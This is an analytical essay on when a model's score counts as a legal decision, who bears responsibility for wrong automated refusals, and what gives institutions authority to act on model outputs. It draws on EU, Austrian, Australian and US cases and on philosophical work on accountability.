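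The tests of effect, routine and burden describe how an institution behaves, but judges use other tests. European courts ask how heavily somebody relied on a score. Australian courts have asked whether an official reached a conclusion and, more recently, how an official's message would appear to its recipient. The same output can therefore be a decision in one country and advice in another. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Judge Lin considered the related question of whether software took enough part in hiring to make its vendor the employers' agent.

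### Article 22

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

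The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU, 2023) reads this right as a general prohibition, so an institution can break the rule even if nobody objects. An institution may use such a decision only if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if a law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person explicitly consents. The conditions are stricter for health data and other sensitive information, where the institution needs explicit consent or a substantial public interest laid down in law.

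The word "solely" seems to leave a loophole. A bank could have an employee click "confirm" on each refusal and then say that a human took part. Whether that would work depends on which act counts as the decision.

### SCHUFA

The CJEU first interpreted Article 22 in a dispute over a credit score. A lender refused a loan to a German woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private credit agency. To predict whether someone will repay, SCHUFA compares them with people who have similar characteristics.

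According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), when OQ asked SCHUFA what information it held on her, SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96 per cent and described its method in general terms. It kept the individual factors and their weights secret, and said that its clients made the actual decisions. Workday likewise says that the employers using its software make the decisions.

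After Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint, OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether a score could itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

In December 2023 the CJEU ruled that a score could be a decision. The judges considered the word "decision" broad enough to include calculating a probability, which SCHUFA's software did automatically. The score also significantly affected OQ. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when a consumer's score was too low.

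This reasoning places the decision at the point when the software produces the score, before the bank's refusal. An employee who considers the file after that cannot stop the decision from being solely automated, as they could if the refusal were the decision. The employee's work matters only as evidence of how strongly the bank relies on the score.

The CJEU was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its method to OQ. The bank would have to, but could not, because SCHUFA had never told the bank how it calculated the score.

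The CJEU took the phrase "almost all cases" from the Wiesbaden court and did not investigate how banks behave. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* points out that the Wiesbaden court had worded its question to suggest that the score was decisive. Other courts therefore still have to establish how a particular lender used a particular score.

### One score, two lenders

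Suppose two banks receive OQ's score of 85.96. The first automatically refuses everyone who scores below 90. At the second, a loan officer reads each applicant's payslips and often lends to people who score below 90. The score is an automated decision when SCHUFA sends it to the first bank, but probably not when SCHUFA sends it to the second.

Nathan Genicot notes in his Verfassungsblog article that a credit agency has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it may not know how its clients will use the score. One solution he considers is to treat every credit score as a decision. He compares this with the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which makes agencies disclose scores whatever their later use. Treating every score as a decision would be simpler, but it would also apply Article 22's prohibition to scores that lenders hardly look at.

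German courts soon reached different results. In March 2025 the regional court in Bamberg inferred from banks' letters and the commercial use of the score that the score was clearly decisive, though not necessarily the only reason for a refusal. Nine days later, LG München II's *Endurteil v. 04.04.2025* (2025) dismissed a similar claim and held that a company need not explain its scoring logic where there is no automated decision. Later that month, LG Bayreuth's *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025* (2025) ordered a credit agency to explain how each piece of data had affected a score.

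PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that in November 2025, seven years after OQ's complaint, the Wiesbaden court found that SCHUFA had violated her right to information.

### Austria's jobseeker algorithm

SCHUFA and the bank were separate companies, but Austria's public employment service, the AMS, built a scoring system for its own advisers to use. This raised the question of whether the CJEU's reasoning also applied within a single institution.

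The system, called AMAS, estimated the probability that a jobseeker would be in work for a certain number of days within a set period. It used age group, sex, nationality group, education, health limitations, caring duties, occupation, career history, the regional job market and the length of the case. It then placed the person in a group with high, medium or low prospects. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the AMS planned to give most support to the middle group. People with low prospects could still use most programmes, but not the expensive specialist training.

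The AMS intended to make AMAS compulsory for advisers from January 2021. In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority banned it from that date unless the AMS found a proper legal basis. The authority accepted that internal guidelines gave advisers the last word, but thought nobody outside the AMS could enforce them. It also argued that advisers with less time for each appointment might routinely adopt the computer's result.

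A federal court overturned the ban that December because advisers made the final decision. The authority appealed to Austria's high administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), which waited for the SCHUFA judgment and ruled two weeks later.

The Verwaltungsgerichtshof held that an adviser's final say did not settle whether the score was a decision, since the bank in the SCHUFA case had the final say too. Guidelines and training might show that advisers did not rely exclusively on AMAS, but AMAS could still have largely determined a jobseeker's group. The lower court had not established what else advisers considered or how much weight they gave it, so the judges sent the case back.

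The judges agreed with the employment service (AMS) that existing law allowed it to use personal data to assess people's job prospects. But they found nothing in its statute that authorised automated decisions, so the AMS would have needed another legal basis if AMAS made such decisions.

In September 2025 the federal court again ruled for the AMS, this time after examining how advisers were to use the system. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* lists the safeguards that persuaded it:

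- Advisers interviewed each jobseeker before assessing them, and considered matters that AMAS ignored, such as motivation, debt and housing.
- They could correct the result and had a duty to do so when they disagreed, and the software could not overwrite a correction.
- They could see what lay behind a classification and ask a colleague to check it.
- Managers could see how often advisers made changes, and could step in if someone accepted every result.

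When a jobseeker disagreed with an adviser's assessment, the adviser also had to record the disagreement. This applied whether or not the assessment matched the one from AMAS, so it did not make departing from the software more work than following it. Polish caseworkers, by contrast, had to give a justification only when they corrected the software's result.

The ruling is weaker as evidence of what advisers would have done. AMAS had run only as a pilot, and the AMS deleted its data in autumn 2020. The court found no sign that advisers would treat the score as decisive despite their instructions. But Polish caseworkers also formally had the final choice, and they rarely used that power.

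Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the authority could still attempt an extraordinary appeal. An appeal would now make little practical difference, because the AMS has abandoned AMAS, which cost about €2.5 million.

### A refusal within a minute

In 2025 the Austrian authority ruled on a much quicker process, in which an energy supplier used a score from the credit agency KSV1870 to refuse a customer a contract within about a minute. The privacy organisation noyb complained about both companies on the customer's behalf. The Datenschutzbehörde (2025) treated the score as an automated decision when it considered whether the companies had breached Article 22. As a regulator's ruling, this carries less weight than a judgment of the high administrative court.

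The energy supplier, like the AMS, could have departed from the score. But a minute is too short to interview a customer, look for missing information and reconsider a result. The AMS had planned time for these steps and had a way to identify advisers who skipped them.

Another Austrian case shows that a court must establish how a score was used in the particular case, not just that such scores are generally important. In April 2019 a mail-order company looked up a customer's credit score. Its system could automatically refuse payment by invoice or instalments if the score was bad. A lower court held that the credit agency therefore had to explain the score. In June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof set that judgment aside because the lower court had not established that anyone made a decision about this customer, let alone that the score had strongly influenced it.

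| Case | What followed the score | Automated decision? |
|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA, 2023 | Banks refused almost every applicant whose score was too low | Yes, if those facts were right |
| KSV1870, 2025 | The supplier refused the contract within about a minute | Yes |
| AMAS, 2025 | An adviser interviewed the jobseeker and could correct the result | No |
| Mail-order customer, 2026 | The lower court had not established any particular decision | Unresolved |

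The 2026 ruling spares credit agencies from having to treat every score as a decision, which Genicot's solution would require. But it is hard on people who don't know why a company turned them down. They may want an explanation to find out whether a score was responsible, but they have no right to one until someone establishes that it was.

### A letter that nobody decided to send

People in the European cases wanted protection from an automated decision. Joseph Pintarich, an Australian taxpayer, wanted to hold the tax office to one.

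In 2014 Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, of which roughly A$335,000 was interest for late payment. His accountant asked it to cancel the interest. An officer entered information into a template, and the computer produced a letter agreeing to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015. The letter described this as a "payout figure" that included interest. The officer did not read the letter before it went out. Pintarich showed it to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time.

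The tax office later said it had not cancelled the interest, and in 2016 it agreed to cancel only a small part. Pintarich argued that the letter had already decided the matter. He lost by two judges to one in the Federal Court of Australia, in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018).

The majority agreed with Pintarich about what the letter appeared to mean. But they held that a decision to cancel interest required both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward act expressing it. The officer had reached no conclusion about the interest, so there was no decision. They accepted that this might seem unfair, but thought it unlikely that officers would often appear to have made a decision without having reached a conclusion.

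Justice Kerr disagreed. He would have asked whether the officer was doing the agency's normal work and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. The officer had the authority to cancel the interest, and it was his job to deal with Pintarich's request. If the officer had dictated a letter, signed it without checking and sent it with a typist's mistake, the tax office could not have disowned it by arguing that he had meant something else.

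Kerr also had in mind software that decides without human involvement when he wrote that "the legal conception of what constitutes a decision cannot be static". If every decision needs a mental process, an agency that automates a whole scheme makes no decisions, and people may have nothing to challenge. Parliament can prevent this by providing that a computer's decision counts as the agency's, as it did for the registration of business names. The majority themselves described their test as a general statement that might not suit every issue.

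### How an official act looks from outside

In *eSafety Commissioner v Baumgarten*, decided on 18 February 2026, the same court again considered what counts as a decision. The case did not involve AI. Celine Baumgarten had criticised a primary school teacher in a post on the social media platform X, and someone complained to Australia's online safety regulator. An official there, Samantha Caruana, concluded that the post probably did not meet the legal threshold for removal. She also had no authority to order its removal.

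Caruana nevertheless reported the post through X's portal for legal requests and cited the Online Safety Act. Boughey (2026) writes in *The Government is not the same as us* that X took 1 hour and 13 minutes to block the post in Australia. When Baumgarten sought a review, the regulator replied that it had made only an informal request, so there was no decision to review.

A tribunal rejected that argument, and all three judges of the Federal Court of Australia dismissed the regulator's appeal. The main consideration was what the message objectively conveyed. Caruana's intentions were relevant but not decisive, and the tribunal could also consider how X had understood her. The regulator had called its message a request, but the message looked like an order and X acted on it as one.

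The implications for automated decisions are less clear. Boughey, a law professor, thinks governments may no longer be able to avoid review by saying that no human mind was behind an output. The law firm Moray & Agnew finds the two cases hard to reconcile and advises treating *Pintarich* with caution. It also sees a problem with the objective approach, because if Caruana's message was a removal notice, X might have broken the law when it later restored the post.

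The judges did not go as far as Boughey. Two of them said they did not need to discuss decisions made without human thought, and found nothing in the *Pintarich* majority's reasoning "directly inconsistent" with their own. Justice Horan noted that Caruana, unlike the tax officer, had made a conscious choice to act. The dispute was about what kind of decision she had made. *Baumgarten* makes it easier to argue that a wholly automated refusal is open to review, but the court has not yet decided such a case.

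### What legislators have written

Legislators can avoid some of this uncertainty by defining the software a law covers, but their definitions set very different thresholds.

The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses, including recruitment, eligibility for public benefits and emergency triage. A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk category if it does not materially influence decisions, for example because it performs only a "preparatory task". A system that profiles people is never exempt. Software that puts every CV into the same layout might be exempt, but software that scores applicants would not be.

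New York City's law on hiring software covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this only if the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways.

In 2024 Colorado's legislature passed an AI act with a lower threshold, and in 2025 it postponed the act's start. As passed, the act covered a system that was a "substantial factor" in an important decision, meaning that it assisted the decision and could alter the outcome. For US federal agencies, the test in the White House budget office's April 2025 guidance is whether an output is a "principal basis" for a decision with significant effects.

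California's civil rights rules on employment cover software that makes a decision or "facilitates" a human one, but its privacy rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business falls outside the privacy rules if a person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

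Suppose a recruiter reads every application and marks it on four criteria, each worth 25 per cent, and one of the four is a score from software. The table compares the American definitions, assuming each applied to this employer.

| Definition | Does it cover the score? |
|---|---|
| California, civil rights rules | Yes, because the score helps the recruiter decide |
| Colorado, 2024 act | Yes, because the score could change the result |
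| New York City | No, because the score counts no more than the other criteria |
| US federal guidance | Probably not, because three-quarters of the mark comes from elsewhere |
| California, privacy rules | No, because the recruiter reviews everything and can decide otherwise |

If the employer raised the score's weight to 28 per cent and lowered the others to 24, New York's definition would cover the score, though few applicants would get a different result. An employer can therefore stay outside the law by adjusting its weights slightly.

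### The proposal to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The new text would list the situations in which automated decisions are allowed, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to them. It would also make clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

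The change would have more effect on when institutions may use automated decisions than on what counts as one. An energy supplier could more easily argue that it needed an automatic credit check before signing a contract, even if an employee could have done the check. The change would not have helped the AMS, because its classification of jobseekers did not rest on a contract.

The package goes well beyond the technical corrections that such proposals usually contain. The Austrian Datenschutzbehörde predicted in its *Newsletter Nr. 03/25* (2025) that the European Parliament and the member states' governments would negotiate for at least two to three years. If so, the present Article 22 will remain in force until at least the end of 2027.

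### A triage score under two tests

Suppose a hospital's software labels each emergency patient "urgent" or "can wait". A nurse examines the patient, sees the label and may change it. Nurses change the label for 30 out of 1,000 patients.

The SCHUFA test depends on whether the nurses draw strongly on the label. They follow it 97 per cent of the time, but they might have reached the same view without it, so the hospital asks them to record their own opinion before they see it. Their opinion differs from the label for 150 patients. After seeing the label, they follow it in 120 of those cases and keep to their own view in 30.

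The software's label therefore stood in 80 per cent of the disagreements. The CJEU set no numerical threshold, but a court could well conclude that the nurses draw strongly on the label. It would also have to consider the effect on the patient, since an extra two hours' wait could kill someone with internal bleeding but hardly matters for a sprained wrist.

If the label counted as an automated decision, the hospital would need either the patient's explicit consent or a law authorising the system in the public interest, because the software uses health data. An unconscious patient cannot consent, so the hospital would probably need such a law.

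California's privacy rules, by contrast, would not cover the software, even leaving aside their exemptions for medical data. The nurses understand the label, examine the patient and have the power to change the result, which is enough human involvement even though they deferred to the label 120 times. The rules would apply at night if a single nurse had 40 people waiting and accepted each label without examining anyone.

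A Californian hospital could therefore show that it met the test by documenting what its nurses do, but a European hospital would also need to know what its own nurses would have decided without the software.

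## Who is held responsible for the outcome

A court's finding that a score was a decision does not settle who is responsible for it. When a refusal turns out to be wrong, the vendor tends to say that its customer decides, the customer says that its staff decide, and the staff say that the software recommended it. Workday makes the vendor's argument in its defence. *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants* (Montgomery, 2026) describes a chain in which each participant can shift responsibility to the next.

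Suppose a council buys software to help decide which older people get help at home. The vendor's model predicts how many hours of paid care each applicant will use in the coming year. Anna's daughter has always looked after her without pay, so the records show no paid care and Anna gets a low score. A doctor's letter on page nine of Anna's file explains that her daughter has just moved abroad, but the official has ten minutes per file and approves the recommended refusal without reaching the letter. A month later, Anna falls getting out of the bath and breaks her hip.

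| | What they chose | Could they see the error? | Could they stop it? | What did it cost them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Paid care as the target | It knew the records left out family care, but never saw Anna's file | Yes, by changing the target | Nothing, unless the council cancels the contract |
| Council managers | The software, the cut-off and ten minutes per file | Only by checking a sample of refusals | Yes, by allowing more time | Nothing, and they saved the price of her care |
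| Official | To approve the refusal | Yes, by reading the whole file | Yes, with a written justification | Perhaps a reprimand |
| Anna | Nothing | She knew her daughter had left, but not how the score worked | Only by appealing | A broken hip |

Anna suffers nearly all the harm, although she had the least power to prevent the mistake. Philosophers and social scientists have offered several explanations for why no one is held responsible in cases like hers.

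### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). It arises when so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. The choices in the table fit this description, since the vendor, the managers and the official each did something that led to the refusal.

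In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), Thompson holds people responsible for an outcome if they helped cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion, and he interprets these excuses strictly. Ignorance doesn't excuse an official who was negligent in not knowing. Failing to foresee Anna's particular case doesn't excuse managers if they should have expected mistakes of that kind when they allowed ten minutes per file. Thompson also rejects the excuse that a colleague would have refused her anyway, because every colleague could say the same and nobody would be responsible.

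He does accept that the harm an organisation causes can exceed the sum of its members' faults. The philosophers Braham and van Hees argue that "many hands" covers two problems. In a responsibility void, people together produce an outcome for which none of them is responsible. When responsibility is fragmented, different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. Responsibility for Anna's refusal is fragmented, because the vendor can answer for the target, the managers for the ten minutes and the official for the unread letter, but no one can answer for the whole refusal.

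### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machine learning can create real gaps in responsibility. As Rubel, Castro and Pham summarise his reasoning in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, some systems change their own rules as they operate, so nobody has enough control over them to take responsibility for what they do. One of his examples is a lung cancer system that gives many healthy patients a false alarm. His argument applies to the column about seeing the error. If even the vendor could not have predicted how its model would treat someone like Anna, blaming the vendor seems unfair.

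Rubel and colleagues reply that people are also responsible for what they did before the machine acted. Matthias imagines a toy that learns its way around a home and injures a child. The manufacturer may have been unable to predict the movement that injured the child, but it chose how thoroughly to test the toy and whether to sell one heavy and unpredictable enough to knock a child over. A hospital can't predict each false alarm, but it can count them and stop using the software if there are too many.

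Rubel and colleagues leave open whether genuine responsibility gaps exist. There isn't one in Anna's case, because the vendor chose the target and knew what the records left out.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the person nearest an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the reputation of the technology. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

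Elish's main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in the steam generator, so operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although the managers had ignored a recurring fault and the designers had left out information the operators needed.

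The official in Anna's case was in a similar position. She had the formal power to stop the refusal, but her managers gave her too little time to see that she should.

Elish acknowledges that the operator doesn't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer rather than the technicians. Elish suggests that crumple zones are most likely to form right after a highly publicised accident, whereas the Therac-25's faults emerged slowly. Wrong refusals also usually come to light slowly, if at all, so many officials may escape blame because nobody notices the mistake. Elish's account concerns public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability, and it doesn't explain why the gaps in accountability arise. The malpractice experiments don't test this account, because the radiologists in those stories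 could have found the abnormality themselves.

Montgomery adds that an institution can blame the machine when that suits it better. Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a grieving passenger about a discounted fare. In 2024 the airline argued before a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements. The tribunal held the airline responsible.

### Agency laundering

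Rubel and colleagues imagine the head of a university department who wants to abolish a subject. She appoints a committee of people she knows will abolish it, then tells angry colleagues that the committee decided. They call this agency laundering, and say that a person or organisation does it by meeting five conditions:

1. They are morally responsible for some matter.
2. They give another person or process a part in causing what happens.
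3. They present that person or process as having qualities such as neutrality or reliability.
4. In doing so, they obscure how far they caused the outcome themselves.
5. As a result, they fail to account for it adequately.

The council managers would be laundering their agency if they told Anna only that "the assessment found a low level of need". They would be hiding the cut-off they chose and the money they saved. They could be doing this even if the refusal were correct, because the wrong is in avoiding a demand for reasons.

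From 2012, the Houston school district used a company's secret formula to rate teachers by their pupils' test results, and in the first three years it removed between 20 and 25 per cent of those rated ineffective. Teachers could not check their scores. The district said correcting one score would mean paying to run the whole analysis again, which could change every other teacher's rating. Pupils can do badly for many reasons besides their teacher, but the district defended the formula as a reliable measure of pupils' progress.

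Rubel and colleagues defend "laundering" as more than a metaphor because their definition separates cases that look alike. Uber's predictions of higher "surge" fares count as laundering because they attract drivers whose arrival can make the surge disappear, and Uber has then attributed the fares to the market. Its reminders to drivers that they are close to an earnings goal don't count, since their purpose is plain.

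Rubel and colleagues are arguably too generous to the Wisconsin courts. A judge there cited a risk score when sentencing Eric Loomis, and the state's supreme court upheld the sentence because the judge had also given independent reasons. Rubel and colleagues think that requiring independent reasons prevents judges from laundering responsibility through the score, though they concede that this judge may have been rationalising it. Anyone who sees a score first can look for reasons to support it, so written reasons don't prove that the score made no difference.

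### Are the gaps a matter of design?

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that gaps in responsibility arise from choices about how to design AI and the institution that uses it, not from AI alone. They use the term "ethics sink" for cases where people wrongly treat a machine as able to bear responsibility and this hides a gap.

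One argument for holding people responsible starts from how bureaucracies work. An agency can hold officials to its rules because officials care about their jobs, rank and freedom. Software can't take an official's place in this system, since an operator can delete or rewrite whatever makes it respond to a penalty. The opacity of AI doesn't excuse managers from responsibility either, because they already supervise people whose minds they can't see into by judging their work. If software highlights the points on which two documents disagree, for example, a person can read both documents and check.

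Schmitz and Bryson therefore propose three rules for public agencies:

- Keep clear and just lines of human accountability, in which the people who answer for a decision also have real discretion over it.
- Make sure that staff can verify that the system is working correctly.
- Use AI only where it doesn't weaken the agency's ability to carry out the law faithfully or provide long-term stability.

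The second rule is harder to follow than the document example suggests. An official can't check a prediction that Anna will need four hours of care a week by reading her file, because a prediction can be reasonable and still turn out wrong. To check such predictions, the agency has to compare many of them with what happened later. The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems, but Montgomery reports that in June 2026 the European Parliament voted to postpone the obligations for hiring and other stand-alone systems to December 2027.

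Responsibility is harder to assign when nobody has behaved unreasonably. *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026) describes a hypothetical city that uses one system to coordinate traffic, energy, policing and budgets. After early successes, officials let the system set its own intermediate goals. Investment shifts towards thriving neighbourhoods. Police patrol more where they have recorded more incidents, and so record still more there. No single decision is clearly wrong, but together the decisions widen existing inequalities.

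Schmitz and Bryson could fairly reply that people chose the system's goals and gave up the power to approve each change. But a choice can contribute to harm without being careless. Schmitz and Bryson want to show that any institutional design that allows ethics sinks is "evidently negligent", which seems too harsh on officials who took sensible precautions but faced an effect nobody had predicted. Checking individual outputs wouldn't have revealed the problem, since each looked reasonable.

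Thompson proposes that an institution appoint named overseers, an approach that doesn't depend on finding a past fault. The overseers would monitor how the institution works and, when a harmful pattern appears, change the design or recommend changes. They would be at fault if they ignored the pattern. Overseers need both independence and knowledge, but these tend to conflict because people who know an organisation well often depend on friends inside it. In Santoro's city, an overseer would also need access to the vendor's system and the authority to have its goals changed.

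### Explaining someone else's decision

Clear lines of accountability are of little use if the person who explains a decision doesn't know the reasons for it. *Let Me Explain* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2025) examines three workplaces where experts could not easily overrule an AI system but still had to present its decisions to clients. The researchers observed loan consultants at a large German bank for about 31 days, seed sorters at a biotechnology company for about 170 days, and recruiters at a consumer goods company for about 180 days. They also interviewed experts and clients and examined company documents. They did the fieldwork at different times between 2018 and 2025.

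At the bank, consultants entered a customer's details and the AI approved or refused the loan. It gave its reasons on a page that consultants often found baffling. They were afraid of looking unnecessary, so they hid the page and offered explanations of their own, such as a new income threshold. One insisted that a customer must have a bad entry in his credit history, although the customer said he had no outstanding debts. Customers rarely argued, but some thought about trying another bank. Most customers came only once or a few times over several years, so consultants had little chance to learn that their explanations were failing.

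The seed sorters had always judged seeds by sight and touch. When machines took over this task, the sorters too began by inventing familiar reasons for the machines' judgments, such as poor colour. But the supply chain managers they served complained that these reasons were too vague to show which country a batch would suit. The sorters then studied the machine's images, worked out how certain patterns related to later growth, and taught the managers to read them. The managers came to rely on the sorters more.

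The recruiters started from a weaker position, because senior managers already doubted their judgement. They welcomed the AI's personality scores as objective evidence and displayed them openly. Managers soon wanted to know whether a score of 59 was good or bad. The recruiters then spent four months working with the developers on a new report that compared each candidate with strong and weak employees and suggested interview questions. After that, managers followed the recruiters' advice more often. Mayer and colleagues suspect that the recruiters may lose standing in the long run, because their contribution is not visible in the report, but the fieldwork ended too soon to tell.

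Mayer and colleagues conclude that experts kept their authority when regular contact taught them what their clients needed. The study covered only three organisations, so it can't rule out other explanations. One is that the bank's customers were the only clients whose own cases the AI decided. The sorters and recruiters were explaining decisions to colleagues, who could keep asking until they got a useful answer, but Anna is much more like a bank customer.

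The loan consultants did almost the reverse of agency laundering, since they presented the AI's decision as their own. The customer still didn't learn the real reason, and might have wasted weeks trying to correct a credit record that had no errors. The recruiters came closer to laundering. They had chosen which employees the report compared candidates with, but presented the result as free of their own judgement.

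### Who should pay?

Some harm remains even when everyone acts reasonably. In the earlier eye-screening example, the software missed 26 of 200 people with the disease while performing as expected from its trial. There may be nobody to blame, but someone still has to bear the loss. The rule for who pays also affects how carefully institutions check their software and whether they adopt it.

Suppose Anna's council wrongly refuses 50 people a year and each loses €4,000, a total of €200,000. The council could spend €40,000 a year on giving officials time to check every refusal, which would catch four errors in five. The vendor could spend €10,000 a year on choosing a better target, which would reduce the wrong refusals from 50 to 20. With both measures, four errors would remain, and the total annual cost, including the harm, would be €66,000. The table shows what happens if everyone wrongly refused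 receives full compensation and each party minimises its own costs.

| Who pays compensation | Does the council fund checks? | Does the target improve? | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The official alone | No | No | €200,000 |
| The council alone | Yes | Yes, at the council's expense | €66,000 |
| The council and the vendor, half each | No | Yes | €90,000 |

If only the reviewer is liable, responsibility falls on an official who can't hire more staff or change the target. She might read files in her own time, or protect herself by approving every doubtful application. The council has no financial reason to give her more time, and it may adopt poor software too readily because it doesn't pay for the software's mistakes.

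Under **strict liability**, the council pays for wrong refusals even if nobody was careless, so it has a reason to fund the checks and to pay the vendor for a better target. But this works only if enough people claim. If only one in ten wrongly refused people did, the checks would save the council at most €16,000 and cost €40,000, so it would drop them. That rate is plausible, since Medicare Advantage patients appealed only about 12 per cent of denials.

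Strict liability can also discourage useful software if it doesn't apply to human decisions. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 80 people a year and the software would wrongly refuse 50. A council that has to pay for the software's errors but not for the officials' may keep relying on officials, even though they make more errors.

If the vendor pays half of the compensation, it has a reason to improve the target. Once it does, the checks prevent only 16 more errors, worth €64,000. The council's half of that saving is €32,000, less than the checks cost, so it stops checking. No other fixed split solves the problem in this example. The council would keep checking only if it bore at least 62.5 per cent of the compensation, which leaves at most 37.5 per cent for the vendor. The vendor would have to bear at least about 42 per cent to have a reason to improve the target while the council checks.

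Dividing liability by type of mistake, as the idea of fragmented responsibility suggests, would be better. The vendor would pay for errors caused by the target, and the council for those its staff should have caught. Anna's refusal was both types of mistake, so lawyers would argue over who should pay. Vendor liability is most useful where the vendor knows about a fault that its customers can't detect. It may also lead vendors to raise prices or avoid risky uses.

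Bagave, Westberg and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems*, propose that clinicians and AI developers be jointly accountable for decisions made with AI. They argue that AI weakens clinicians' control over a decision and their understanding of it. Developers would remain separately accountable for their product and how they built it. They expect joint accountability to reduce scapegoating and encourage the two groups to share information. They also cite a concern that making developers legally accountable for AI decisions could discourage institutions from using AI.

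The framework is presented without empirical evidence and doesn't specify how a hospital and a developer would divide damages. If "joint" means only that everyone is accountable, the problem of many hands returns, and each side can hope that the other will catch the mistake. A rule that let patients recover the full amount from either party, and left the two to settle their shares afterwards, would protect patients better.

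The case for sharing information is stronger. Suppose the vendor tells Anna's council that 40 of the 50 wrong refusals fall among the 200 refused applicants who have had a relative looking after them. Checking only those 200 files would cost €8,000 instead of €40,000 and catch 32 errors instead of 40. Even a council that expected few claims might pay for that smaller check.

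## What gives an institution the right to act on a model's output

Compensation and better checks deal with decisions that go wrong. But even if the score were right about her, Anna could ask what gives the council the right to use it to decide how much help she gets. Judging a case correctly doesn't give someone the authority to decide it. A retired judge watching a trial from the public gallery may reach a better verdict than the jury, but only the jury's verdict has legal force.

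### The argument from accuracy

Suppose officials get 1,200 of 10,000 disability claims wrong each year, and a model would get 800 wrong. If the agency leaves the decisions to its officials, 400 more people a year get the wrong result. If an official wrongly refuses a woman's claim, she is no better off than if a model had done so. She could fairly complain that the agency had put its officials' role before her interests.

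*Law and Empathy in the Automated State* (Coglianese, 2023) describes how the US Veterans Administration adopted an AI system to identify veterans at high risk of suicide because it did this better than experienced psychiatrists. The psychiatrists would have missed more people who needed urgent care.

The philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of authority supports this argument. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he held that one person normally has authority over another if the other would act better on the reasons she already has by following that person's instructions than by relying on her own judgement. For example, a walker who needs to get off a mountain before dark does better by following a guide. She should let the guide's instruction replace her own guess, because she would lose much of the benefit of the guide's knowledge by weighing one against the other. Similarly, a radiologist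 who would find more tumours by following software than by trusting her own impression should follow the software.

Raz's theory also limits the argument. Authority depends on the person and the subject, so a model that is better than most doctors may have no authority over a specialist who is better still. Raz left open whether a clearly mistaken instruction is still binding, but he pointed out that people can recognise one without redoing the reasoning behind it. For example, if exactly one of thirty numbers has a decimal fraction, anyone can see that a whole-number total is wrong without adding them up again. Similarly, the nurse in the sepsis case saw the dialysis catheter and knew that the fluids were risky without checking how the software had produced its alert. On some matters, such as whom to marry, it is more important to decide for oneself than to decide well.

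A lower error rate can also hide a change in who bears the errors. If the officials' 1,200 mistakes were 600 wrong refusals and 600 wrong awards, and the model's 800 were 700 wrong refusals and 100 wrong awards, the model would make fewer mistakes but refuse 100 more people who were entitled to help.

Raz's theory is better at explaining why a reviewer should follow good software than why an institution has power over the person whose case it decides. A radiologist and her patient both want to find the tumour, so software that helps one helps the other. But a ranking that helps an employer choose does not help the applicant ranked 400th act on her own reasons. A benefit claimant is somewhere in between. She has reason to want public money to go to the people entitled to it, but that doesn't explain why this agency, using this model, should decide who is entitled.

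### Power and the duty to explain it

In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) uses the title phrase for automated systems that people use to exercise power over others, by largely determining what those others may know, what they may have and what their options are. He argues that such power must serve a justified purpose, follow proper procedures, and be held by people with the right to exercise it. Accuracy helps meet only the first of these requirements.

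Lazar's reason is that power over other people threatens their freedom, equality and ability to govern themselves, even when someone uses it well. Citizens would have good reason to overthrow a wise and kind dictator. A good enough result can outweigh this objection but doesn't remove it. Anna's council could give everyone the right number of hours and still be open to the objection if the vendor had decided what counted as need, because nobody authorized the vendor to decide that.

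In an earlier paper, *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), Lazar derives a duty to explain from the same idea. Citizens give officials the right to govern, much as a person gives consent. Consent is doubtful if people can't know what they are consenting to, and they can't sensibly withdraw it without knowing how the other party is behaving. Officials must therefore be able to show that they are using their power properly.

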